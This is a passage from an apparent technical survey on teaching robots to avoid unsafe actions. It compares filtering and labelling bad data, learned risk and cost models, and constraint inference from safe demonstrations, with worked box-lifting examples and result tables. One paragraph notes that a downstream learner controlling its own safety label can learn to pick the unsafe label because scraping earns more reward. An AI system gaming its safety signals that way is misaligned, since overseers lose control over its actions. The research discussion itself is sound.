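The knife experiment tested the edited π0.5 on a real arm. In 20 attempts at a handle-first handover, it completed 15 handovers, 12 handle-first and 3 blade-first. One in five completed handovers was still dangerous, so Wang and colleagues are right to warn that their method is not "a certified safety layer".

### Filtering and labelling in language models

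Research on language models offers more direct comparisons between removing bad data and labelling it. In the earliest of these experiments, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), the models were small, with 124 million parameters. An automatic classifier scored each sentence of the training text for toxicity, and a marker before the sentence labelled it good or bad. Text generated from the good marker had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary likelihood training on the same text. Marking individual sentences worked much better than marking whole documents, which suggests that a robot's labels should also apply to steps instead of rollouts.

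The filtered models trained only on the better documents, repeated until they had processed the same amount of text. Filtering came second to labelling at avoiding toxic text and personal information, and first at following Python's style rules. It seemed to reduce general ability more on the personal information and Python style tasks, where the filtered models' output differed most from that of a much stronger model. But on a test of working code, filtering was the only method to match ordinary training when models had 100 attempts per problem.

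Weighting the data by reward improved behaviour only slightly and clearly reduced the models' ability. Labels worked best when used from the start of training. On the personal-information task, the average score for unwanted content was 0.0013 with labels throughout and 0.0018 with labels only in the second half. No method made the models secure against hostile prompts. Unwanted content kept increasing with every method over ten rounds of increasingly effective attacks.

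Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, introduced the labels only after the main training. They trained models of about a billion parameters on a constant amount of clean web text, plus between 0% and 25% text from 4chan, an internet forum known for offensive posts. As expected, models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic output.

They then used human toxicity labels to find directions in the models' internal activations that correspond to toxicity, and shifted the activations in the opposite direction as the models generated text. After this steering, models trained on some forum text were less toxic than the model trained on none, although too much forum text reversed the benefit. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so steering against it does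 more damage. The models trained on more forum text were also trained on more text overall, which could explain some of the improvement. Similarly, a behaviour prior trained without examples of contact may have no clear representation of contact to steer away from.

Filtering is most useful when the knowledge itself is dangerous and someone may try to restore it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. Filtering did not measurably reduce the models' unrelated abilities, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text. They could still use dangerous information in their prompts. A labelled model would be a poor choice for dangerous knowledge, because it learns the material and anyone who can change the label can ask for it.

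A downstream learner can undermine a robot's labels in the same way. If it controls the label and scraping the wall earns more reward, it can learn to choose the unsafe label. Developers can prevent this by setting the label to safe and keeping it there, but later training can still amplify any remaining probability of unsafe actions, as it can after filtering. Unlike the details of a biological weapon, pressing against a wall is easy for a learner to rediscover by trial and error.

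For robots, the choice depends more on what the bad records contain. Filtering loses little when good demonstrations are plentiful and cover the states the robot will meet. Labelling is more attractive when data are scarce or when failed attempts include useful movements and recoveries. But it needs more accurate labels. If someone wrongly marks a safe lift as bad, a filter only discards it, whereas a policy trained to steer away from bad records learns to avoid it.

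## Learning a separate estimate of risk from unsafe rollouts

Developers can also let the prior imitate good behaviour and use unsafe rollouts to train a second model that estimates how dangerous an action is. In the box example, a prior trained on straight lifts might give the safe slant and the press against the wall a probability of 1% each. A risk model trained on labelled presses might estimate a 90% risk of a violation for the press and 5% for the slant. Rejecting every lift with an estimated risk above 50% then removes the press and keeps the slant, which no cut-off on the prior's probabilities could do. If this check stays in place while the robot acts, it can also stop a downstream learner from pressing after it has learned that pressing earns more reward.

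### Estimating the risk of a skill

*Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (Zhang and Guo, 2025; revised 2026) applies this idea to skills. Its method, Safe Skill Planning (SSkP), uses SPiRL's encoder, decoder and skill prior, with each code representing ten actions. A risk predictor $P(s,z)$ estimates the chance that running skill $z$ from state $s$ leads to a violation.

A pair $(s,z)$ counts as unsafe if a violation followed within ten steps. The obvious next step would be to label every other pair as safe, but Zhang and Guo object that a skill can bring the robot very close to a violation without causing one. In the box, a lift that drifts 2.9 cm and misses the wall would then count as a safe example. Demonstrations also contain very few actual violations. Zhang and Guo therefore treat the other pairs as unlabelled and use *positive-unlabelled learning*, a technique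 for data with only one confirmed class, which here is "unsafe". Training minimises

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{D_p}[-\ln P] + \max\Big\{-\xi,\; \mathbb{E}_{D_u}[-\ln(1-P)] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{D_p}[-\ln(1-P)]\Big\},$$

where $D_p$ contains the known unsafe pairs, $D_u$ the unlabelled ones, and $\lambda$ is the estimated share of unsafe pairs. The first term favours a high predicted risk for known unsafe pairs. The difference inside the braces estimates the loss on the pairs that really are safe. It starts with the loss from calling every unlabelled pair safe, then subtracts the part that comes from unsafe pairs hidden among them.

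Suppose lifts that pass close to the wall make up 5% of the unlabelled pairs and half of the known unsafe ones, and $\lambda$ is 8%. Hidden unsafe lifts near the wall should then make up 4% of the unlabelled pairs, so the predicted risk for lifts near the wall is 4/5, or 80%. An ordinary classifier trained on 10 unsafe pairs and 1,000 supposedly safe ones would have 5 unsafe examples near the wall and 50 treated as safe, so it would predict a risk of 9%. The correction depends on a good estimate of $\lambda$, since a value of 4% would halve the predicted risk. It also assumes that the hidden unsafe pairs resemble the recorded ones.

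Without the maximum, the loss, like SAFER's contrastive term, could fall without limit as the network's predictions for the recorded unsafe pairs approached certainty. Zhang and Guo set $\xi$ to 0, so the estimated loss on safe pairs cannot go below zero.

Another weakness of the labels is that the skill code in an unsafe pair may not represent the skill that caused the violation. Near the end of a trajectory, too few actions remain for the encoder, so Zhang and Guo instead draw the code for each recorded state from the skill prior, which gives a plausible skill for that state. An ideal predictor trained on these pairs would learn which states are dangerous but not which skills are dangerous in them. That information has to come from online learning, when the agent records the skills it actually ran.

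### Refining a skill before running it

Before running each skill, SSkP draws 512 codes from a Gaussian based on the current policy and predicts their risks. It then fits a new Gaussian to the 64 codes with the lowest predicted risk and repeats, for six rounds in total. The robot runs a skill drawn from the last Gaussian, and SSkP uses the outcome to update the risk predictor. The policy learns from reward with a KL penalty towards the skill prior, as in SPiRL.

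Suppose a policy in the box has learned that scraping the wall earns reward. Its drift to the right has a mean of 2.5 cm and a standard deviation of 1 cm, so it touches the wall 31% of the time. If the predicted risk rises steadily to the right, one round of planning moves the mean to about 0.85 cm and narrows the standard deviation to 0.43 cm, which reduces the chance of contact to less than one in a million. Planning does not use reward, which affects only the Gaussian it starts from.

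Zhang and Guo tested SSkP on four simulated robots, counting a violation when a robot fell over or hit its head on the ground. The demonstrations were 100,000 steps from an agent trained for ten million steps with SMBPO, one of the competing methods. Each method then trained online for one million steps. The table shows average reward per step divided by total violations, multiplied by 1,000, where higher is better. Standard deviations are over five runs.

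| Method | Ant | Cheetah | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSkP | 23.5 ± 16.0 | 173.7 ± 28.7 | 8.9 ± 1.9 | 0.72 ± 0.34 |
| Recovery RL | 13.1 ± 13.2 | 146.3 ± 22.0 | 7.1 ± 1.9 | 0.71 ± 0.24 |
| SMBPO | 28.7 ± 16.7 | 147.0 ± 37.6 | 5.7 ± 1.2 | 0.69 ± 0.10 |
| CPQ | 11.8 ± 2.2 | 92.3 ± 44.7 | 6.2 ± 0.7 | 0.38 ± 0.05 |

SSkP has the best average on three robots, but its lead over Recovery RL, which switches to a separate recovery policy when the robot is in danger, is smaller than the variation between runs. The ratio also rises when a method earns more reward with the same number of violations. On Cheetah, Hopper and Humanoid, SSkP had about as many violations as the next-best method apart from CPQ, so much of its advantage there came from higher reward. CPQ had the fewest violations but hardly learned the tasks.

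The ablations are better evidence for the risk model itself. On Ant and Hopper, removing the predictor substantially worsened the trade-off between reward and violations, even though the agent kept the same learned skills. Choosing the lowest-risk skill from a single batch did better than having no predictor but worse than full planning.

### From bad trajectories to costly steps

SSkP requires a record of when each violation happened. Sometimes developers have only whole trajectories labelled as bad, such as recordings of drivers who ran red lights. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) learns from 50 such "non-preferred" trajectories and 200 unlabelled ones, some good and some bad. Neither set has per-step rewards or costs.

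SafeMIL trains a cost model $\hat c(s,a)$, with values between 0 and 1, by comparing groups of $K$ trajectories, called bags. The score of a bag $B$ is the average total cost of its trajectories:

$$S(B) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{\tau \in B} \sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \hat c(s_t, a_t).$$

With one bag $B_n$ from the non-preferred set and one bag $B_u$ from the unlabelled set, the loss is

$$-\ln \frac{e^{S(B_n)}}{e^{S(B_n)} + e^{S(B_u)}},$$

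which falls as the non-preferred bag's score rises relative to the other.

This comparison turns a label on a whole trajectory into a cost for each step. Suppose every lift starts with the same reach and grasp, then ends with a scrape in bad lifts and a straight lift in clean ones. The reach and grasp add equally to both scores, so the model can lower the loss only by raising the scrape's cost relative to the straight lift's, and nobody has to mark the scrape. But if the operator also reached faster in every bad lift, the model could assign a high cost to fast reaching as well.

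Bags make the comparison more reliable because a single unlabelled trajectory may be as bad as a labelled one. If a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled trajectories is good, a bag of $K$ trajectories contains at least one good one with probability $1 - (1-\alpha)^K$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, this probability is 10% for one trajectory and over 99.99% for 128, the bag size in the main experiments.

The policy then clones the unlabelled data, weighting each trajectory by $\exp(-\text{estimated cost}/\beta)$. These weights are never negative, so SafeMIL works like an automatic version of filtering. The cost model is not used after training.

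Burnwal and colleagues compared it with cloning all the unlabelled data, using six tasks from the offline safety benchmark DSRL. A return of 1 matches that of a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs, and cost is measured as the excess over that policy's cost.

| Task | Cloning: return | Cloning: cost | SafeMIL: return | SafeMIL: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 0.97 | 14.7 | 0.99 | 1.2 |
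| Swimmer, speed limit | 0.87 | 89.8 | 0.87 | 10.2 |
| Ant, speed limit | 1.00 | 38.5 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Circling | 1.08 | 83.4 | 0.94 | 39.2 |
| Reaching goals | 1.70 | 10.3 | 1.46 | 5.6 |
| Pressing buttons | 1.02 | −10.7 | 0.95 | −10.3 |

On the three speed-limit tasks, SafeMIL removed 89–98% of the excess cost with little or no loss of return. Its results were less impressive on the circling task, where T-REX with weighted cloning, an older method that compares individual trajectories, had an excess cost of only 4.8 and a return of 0.88. On the button-pressing task, SafeMIL and cloning both had a lower average cost than the reference, but in the worst fifth of runs their costs exceeded it by 97 and 85 respectively.

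Separation was also easier than it would be in most real logs, because the unlabelled trajectories came only from the lowest and highest quarters of the benchmark's cost range.

### Adding estimated cost to the cloning objective

In *OSIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) allow trajectories of any cost in the unlabelled set, provided they earned a high return. They train a cost model by comparing individual segments instead of bags, and encourage steps from the same segment to have similar internal representations. From these costs, they estimate $Q_c(s,a)$, the total future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. The policy minimises

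$$-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D_U}[\ln \pi(a \mid s)] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s_0, \pi(s_0))\big],$$

where $D_U$ is the unlabelled set. The first term is ordinary cloning. Burnwal and colleagues justify it with a bound showing that a policy close enough to the one that produced the high-return data must also earn a high return. The second term penalises the costs of the policy's own choices, whether or not anyone demonstrated them. It can therefore count directly against an undemonstrated press, which the log-likelihood cannot do.

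The two terms conflict when the log contains unsafe actions. With 80 straight lifts and 20 presses, cloning alone gives the press a probability of 20%. If $k$ is the penalty weight $\alpha$ multiplied by the estimated cost of a press, the probability that optimises the two terms together is 7% at $k = 2$, about 1.9% at $k = 10$ and 1% at $k = 20$. Beyond that, halving the probability requires roughly doubling $k$. OSIL increases $\alpha$ automatically when the policy's choices have a higher estimated cost than the recorded actions.

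Cloning recovered high returns on the same six tasks but had high costs. Averaged over the tasks, OSIL's cost was lower than that of the best competing method by a factor of nearly 2.8. Giving OSIL the true costs instead of the learned ones made little difference on the speed-limit tasks but improved its performance at circling.

### Training values on collisions and policies on successes

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, prevent the policy from imitating collisions at all. Their wheeled robot crosses cluttered rooms with a laser scanner. An offline algorithm, implicit Q-learning, learns the value of each action from both successful and collision trajectories, with a penalty for collisions. The policy then maximises

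$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D_{\text{success}}}\big[e^{\beta A(s,a)} \ln \pi(a \mid s)\big],$$

where $A$ is the advantage according to those values. A collision can therefore influence the policy only by changing the weights of successful actions, for example by lowering the value of a successful action that took the robot through a dangerous gap.

These are the averages over three simulated rooms, one of which supplied the training data.

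| Training | Success | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning successes | 82.2% | 13.1% |
| Offline learning from successes only | 83.3% | 12.3% |
| Offline learning from both, mixed directly | 80.8% | 14.8% |
| Collisions for values only | 85.3% | 10.9% |

Mixing collisions into the policy's training data gave the worst result, much as putting unsafe steps back into PARROT's data did. Using collisions only to learn the values reduced the collision rate by 1.4 percentage points compared with learning from successes alone. This reduction is smaller than the variation between trials, so the evidence for a benefit is modest. In the hardest room, the robot still collided in 25% of attempts.

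### Teaching a world model the difference between success and failure

AFIL uses failures to train a second action generator. *WorldGuide* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses failures to train a *world model*, which predicts how the scene will change if the robot carries out a planned sequence of actions. A world model trained only on successes may predict a successful lift even when the gripper has missed the object.

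WorldGuide first trains the world model on successful and failed trajectories. It then pairs each successful segment with a similar-looking segment from a failure at the same task, taken near the moment when things went wrong, which a vision-language model marks. The loss $\max(0, m - d)$ pushes the predictions for the two segments apart until their distance $d$ reaches a margin $m$. Finally, Liu and colleagues freeze the world model and train a VLA with the usual imitation loss plus a penalty on the distance between the predicted outcome of its actions and a successful outcome. The robot doesn't need the world model when it acts.

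Success on the two-armed benchmark RoboTwin rose at each stage.

| Training | Standard scenes | Randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| World model trained on successes | 82.4% | 81.9% |
| World model trained on successes and failures | 83.0% | 83.5% |
| Plus matched pairs | 85.7% | 86.1% |

Adding failures to the world model's data helped less than matching them with similar successes. Pairing successes with random failures at the same task lowered performance to 78.3% and 77.1%, below the VLA alone. Liu and colleagues attribute this to incidental differences within random pairs, such as scene layout. On a real robot, WorldGuide succeeded in 11 of 60 attempts at difficult placements, compared with 7 of 60 for π0.5.

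These figures, like AFIL's, measure task success, not violations. Matching safe successes with unsafe ones might teach the model to avoid scraping, but it would require labels marking when each violation began. Liu and colleagues already describe data collection and annotation as time-consuming.

### Hazards missing from the unsafe data

Like SAFER, these methods may miss hazards that are absent from their unsafe examples. Burnwal and colleagues acknowledge that OSIL needs sufficient coverage of undesirable behaviour. On the circling task, performance deteriorated as they reduced the number of non-preferred trajectories from 50 to 5. In another test, they included low-reward trajectories among the non-preferred ones, which left high-cost behaviour underrepresented, and none of the methods learned a safe policy on either of the two tasks tested.

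Searching for the lowest predicted risk can make such a gap more dangerous. Suppose the risk predictor in the box example has learned only about the right wall, and predicts less risk the further left the lift is. If the policy starts with a mean 0.2 cm left of centre and a standard deviation of 1 cm, it touches the left wall about 0.3% of the time. Six rounds of SSkP's planning would move the mean just over 3 cm to the left and leave almost no spread, so nearly every lift would touch that wall. Online learning could correct the predictor, but only after some lifts had touched the wall.

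### Wrong risk estimates in unfamiliar states

A risk model can also misjudge a hazard it was trained on when the surroundings change. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, warn that filters built on learned world models can confidently classify risky, unfamiliar situations as safe. Their method therefore treats high uncertainty in the world model as a hazard in itself.

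Uncertainty does not always reveal the error. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Predictions from an ensemble of models agreed closely but were wrong, so the uncertainty score stayed low and the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with the next camera observation. As the error grows, their filter uses the most pessimistic safety estimate from a wider range of possible states. In the same test, this made the car turn away in time. But the filter can react only after an error has been observed, and the underlying safety estimate must still rate the obstacle as dangerous.

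Risk models can sometimes generalise to new tasks. *SAFE* (2025) trains a detector on a VLA's internal features from successful and failed rollouts, and reports state-of-the-art failure detection, including on tasks the detector was not trained on. However, the detector predicts task failure, not safety violations.

### The cost in reward

Avoiding estimated risk can also mean giving up useful actions. SafeMIL earned a lower return than cloning on four of its six tasks, including goal-reaching, where it earned 1.46 compared with 1.70 for cloning. Errors in the estimate can add to this loss. On goal-reaching and button-pressing tasks, policies trained with OSIL's learned costs had low costs but earned less reward than policies trained with the true costs.

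The navigation results are an exception, since success rose as collisions fell. Although collisions made up 10% of their data, Wang and colleagues limited them to 1.5% of the samples used to train the values because they expected a larger share to make the robot too conservative. WorldGuide was similarly sensitive to the weight of its penalty. Doubling it reduced success on RoboTwin by 3.3 percentage points, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the policy avoiding predicted failures instead of completing the task.

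## Inferring what is forbidden from safe demonstrations alone

SAFER, failure guidance and separate risk models all need examples of bad behaviour. But safe demonstrations can show what a demonstrator chose not to do. In the box tasks, scraping along the wall can save a step. If a skilled operator who wants to finish quickly makes 100 lifts and never scrapes the wall, a likely explanation is that scraping is forbidden.

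*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) samples trajectories that have a lower cost than the demonstrated ones and treats them as unsafe. The method requires the task's cost function and the robot's dynamics. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) applies the same cost comparison to randomly simulated robot commands.

### Choosing constraints by likelihood

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank possible constraints by how well they explain the demonstrations. They assume that the reward $R(\xi)$ of each trajectory $\xi$ is known and that the demonstrator is noisily rational, so better trajectories are exponentially more likely. If $C$ is the set of forbidden state–action pairs, an allowed trajectory has probability

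$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi' \text{ allowed by } C} e^{\beta R(\xi')},$$

and a forbidden one has probability zero. A larger $\beta$ means a demonstrator who chooses the best trajectory more reliably. Each new prohibition removes terms from $Z(C)$, which makes the remaining trajectories more likely. The demonstrations gain most when the prohibition removes trajectories with high rewards.

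This method still maximises likelihood, but now over sets of prohibitions, which lets it give an action exactly zero probability. Suppose the scrape has a total reward of −3, the straight lift −4 and a slower slanted lift −5, and the operator always lifts straight up.

| Forbidden lifts | Probability of a straight lift, $\beta = 1$ | Probability of a straight lift, $\beta = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 5% |
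| Scrape | 73% | 95% |
| Scrape and slant | 100% | 100% |

Scobee and Sastry's greedy search repeatedly adds the single constraint that removes the most remaining probability, and stops when the next one would lower the KL divergence between the demonstrations and the model by less than a threshold. At $\beta = 3$, forbidding the scrape lowers this divergence from 3.05 to 0.05 nats. Forbidding the slant could then lower it by only 0.05, which is below the threshold of 0.1 used in their main examples, so the search forbids only the scrape. At $\beta = 1$, which assumes a less rational operator, forbidding the slant lowers the divergence by 0.31 nats, so the search forbids the slant too, even though it is safe.

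The search needs a stopping rule because forbidding something absent from the demonstrations never lowers their likelihood. With no limit on the candidate constraints, forbidding every state–action pair that nobody demonstrated maximises the likelihood. The greedy search is guaranteed to remove at least 63% as much probability as the best set with the same number of constraints.

Knowing the reward also avoids the earlier identification problem, in which a box with a harmless foam wall and a box with a hidden glass rod produced the same log. Assuming that the operator is near-optimal rules out the foam box, because such an operator would press against the foam to save time, and 100 straight lifts would be very surprising.

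The reward and a safe demonstrator are not enough unless the method draws this inference. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) also assumes a near-optimal, safe demonstrator and gives the learner the task reward, but it does not infer constraints. Its learner maximises reward while keeping $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{expert}} \,\|\, \pi)$ small. A policy can keep this divergence small and still scrape sometimes, and maximising reward favours as much scraping as the divergence allows.

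Constraint inference can identify a forbidden action only if the demonstrator would otherwise have been likely to take it. If pressing against the wall were as slow as the slant, the search at $\beta = 3$ would forbid neither. This omission may be harmless on the original task, but a behaviour prior has to work on new tasks, where pressing against the wall might be useful. In Scobee and Sastry's simulated grid, the method missed a forbidden diagonal move because an agent heading for the goal would hardly ever have chosen it.

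Another test used 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. The reward was learned from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The method detected an obstacle in the right place but missed some of its grid cells and marked three free cells as forbidden.

This method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. If just one of 100 lifts includes a scrape, the constraint "no scraping" has a likelihood of zero. The operator must therefore never violate the constraint, or someone must remove the violations first, in which case they already have unsafe examples.

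### A safe set without known rewards

Developers often don't know the demonstrator's reward. Two drivers at the same junction may want different routes and speeds. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, avoid the problem by staying within mixtures of demonstrated behaviour. They describe each policy $\pi$ by its *feature expectations* $\mathbf{f}(\pi)$, the average discounted totals of chosen quantities such as speed or crashes. They assume that each unknown safety cost is a weighted sum of these features and that its expected total must stay below a limit. If two policies meet such a limit, so does any mixture of them. With $k$ demonstrated policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$, the safe set $\mathcal{S}$ therefore contains every policy $\pi$ that satisfies

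$$\mathbf{f}(\pi) = w_1 \mathbf{f}(\pi_1) + \dots + w_k \mathbf{f}(\pi_k)$$

for some non-negative weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$ that add up to one.

Every policy in $\mathcal{S}$ is safe, even if the demonstrators were bad at their tasks. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set has this guarantee without further assumptions. An ordinary constrained reinforcement learning algorithm can then optimise a new reward within $\mathcal{S}$.

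This shows that unsafe actions can be excluded without examples of them. If the features count how often the robot uses each lift, 100 straight lifts produce a set that contains only the straight lift. That excludes the press with certainty, but it also excludes the slant.

The guarantee depends on which features are used. Suppose the only feature for the racing driver is the car's average sideways position. Demonstrations that pass 2 metres to the left and 2 metres to the right average out to the centre, so $\mathcal{S}$ includes driving into the obstacle. The proof does not cover this case, because the cost function for crashes is not a weighted sum of positions. Adding a feature that records crashes solves the problem, but developers must know about the hazard in advance. The features in Lindner and colleagues' driving test included crashing and leaving the street.

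In that test, a simulated car crossed a four-way junction. The method always produced safe policies, and with about 200 demonstrations they also earned high returns. Constraints learned from left and right turns transferred to driving straight ahead, and those learned among very defensive drivers still worked among very aggressive ones, where an idealised imitator became unsafe. When the optimiser found no policy inside $\mathcal{S}$, the car stood still before the junction, which was safe but earned no reward.

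High returns require more assumptions than safety does. The demonstrators must be optimal, or nearly so, for a variety of rewards similar to those of the new tasks. If the true safe set has 100 corners and the demonstrators are exactly optimal, the bound requires about 15,200 demonstrated policies for a 95% chance of losing no reward on a new task.

### One constraint shared by many tasks

In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023), Kim, Swamy and colleagues object that a learner limited to mixtures of demonstrated behaviour might do very badly on a new task. They again assume that the rewards are known, but use demonstrations from several tasks that share a constraint. For example, a kitchen robot shouldn't break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

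For a single task, the method alternates between finding the constraint that best separates the learner's behaviour so far from the demonstrator's and training a policy to earn as much reward as possible under that constraint. If the true constraint is among the candidates, some round produces a policy that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and is nearly as safe. The safety gap shrinks as the rounds continue. This guarantee holds even if the demonstrator isn't optimal.

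If the demonstrations cover only one task, the learned constraint may forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do. A second task can correct this. Suppose the operator also has to put objects on a shelf to the right of the box and uses the slanted lift to reach it. A constraint that fits both tasks can't forbid the slant, but it can still forbid the press, which the operator never used even though it would have saved time in both. Safe demonstrations of both tasks can therefore distinguish the slant from the press, which more straight lifts could not do.

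Kim and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze where a walking robot could pass through walls for a penalty. When the method learned from only one task, it inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning from all ten together approximately recovered the real walls. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them did not work.

Identifying a constraint exactly takes much more data. The paper's theorem requires as many distinct optimal policies as there are state–action pairs, or 400 for a grid with 100 cells and four moves, and the constraint must reduce the reward each demonstrator can earn. A weaker theorem guarantees safety on average over new tasks drawn from the same distribution, but the number of tasks it requires grows with the square of the task's length.

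People only have to supply safe demonstrations, but the method compares them with the learner's own behaviour, which may be unsafe. The learner practises under constraints that are not yet right, so it commits violations during training. This practice should preferably take place in a simulator.

### Imagined violations

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, simulate unsafe behaviour instead of running it. They train a dynamics model on safe demonstrations, randomly change short stretches of the demonstrator's actions, and use the model to predict the results. If a changed stretch has a higher predicted reward than the original, counting the estimated reward after the stretch ends, they treat it as a synthetic example of a violation.

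A short proof justifies this for a perfect demonstrator and perfect predictions. If the better alternative broke no constraint, the demonstrator could have switched to it and received more reward, so the original trajectory would not have been optimal.

In practice, the model has to predict what happens away from the demonstrations, where it has no data. A model trained only on straight lifts may not predict that scraping frees the object sooner, and without that prediction the method has no basis for forbidding scraping. Zhang and colleagues list this dependence on the learned dynamics among their limitations.

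On five simulated robots, policies trained with the learned constraints had 35–97% fewer violations than policies from ICSDICE, which also learns constraints from possibly unsafe data. In four mazes, 4–9% of steps were violations, compared with 14–21% for ICSDICE. Some of these violations came from the controller, which cut across corners on up to 6% of steps even with a correct map. For the simulated robots, policy training also filtered out logged transitions that the constraint marked as unsafe. Expert data alone would contain few such transitions, so training probably used the suboptimal data too.

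### Inferred labels compared with true ones

Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, measured how much is lost by inferring safety labels instead of having them. They used an inferred constraint to label simulated states, then trained a filter that corrects a controller's unsafe commands. For comparison, they trained the same kind of filter on true labels. These are the collision rates:

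| Simulated task | Inferred labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Robot passing an obstacle | 0% | 0% |
| Balancing a pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Car passing an obstacle | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Quadrotor avoiding the ground | 17.1% | 1.5% |

Inference worked about as well as labelling on the two simplest tasks and much worse on the quadrotor. Slower training reduced the quadrotor's rate to 9.3%. The method also needs the dynamics and a controller that pursues the task but ignores safety, because it learns from where the demonstrator departs from that controller.

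Tests on physical robots are rare. In *ILCL*, Cho, Jang and Park (2025) infer rules about order and timing, such as avoiding blue areas until the robot has reached a green one. They learned a rule for inserting a peg from 100 simulated demonstrations, and a real arm then inserted pegs into holes at three new angles while maintaining the required contact. They did not measure how often the real arm broke the rule. In simulation, 63.3% of episodes with new hole angles broke the true rule, though usually by very little. Cho and colleagues partly attribute this to the reinforcement learning step, which treats the inferred rule as a soft limit.

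### Habit, ignorance and inability

A demonstrator may have avoided an action for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose the slant is just as quick as the straight lift, but the operator always lifts straight up, either out of habit or because they have never noticed the slant. Once Scobee and Sastry's search has forbidden the scrape, the model predicts that half the lifts will be slanted, whatever the value of $\beta$. A hundred straight lifts then look like strong evidence against the slant, so the search forbids it too.

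*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies demonstrators who leave out faster movements because they are unable to make them. Operators controlled a real arm with a joystick that moved it along only one axis at a time. A policy cloned from their demonstrations took 100 seconds to pick up and place an object. The paper's method took 12 seconds, because it learned from the demonstrations which states were closer to the goal and left the robot free to find faster movements. A method that treats every shortcut the demonstrators did not take as forbidden would have ruled those movements out.

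Whether to forbid movements faster than those demonstrated depends on why the demonstrator moved slowly. Li and colleagues point out that people sometimes limit a robot's speed during demonstrations for safety. In that case, the faster movements might be the ones to forbid.

These mistakes usually make a robot too cautious, but they can also hide a hazard. If the joystick is too slow for the quick scraping lift, the absence of scrapes is no evidence that contact with the wall is forbidden. A method that can infer either "no fast movements" or "no contact" from the log might infer only the first, which would still allow slow presses.

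Choosing which demonstrations to request can help. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) selects start and goal states whose demonstrations should reduce uncertainty about the constraint. In the box, this could mean requesting a delivery for which the slant is clearly the fastest lift. An operator who lifts straight up out of habit might then use the slant and show that it is allowed, but one whose joystick can't make the movement would still not use it.
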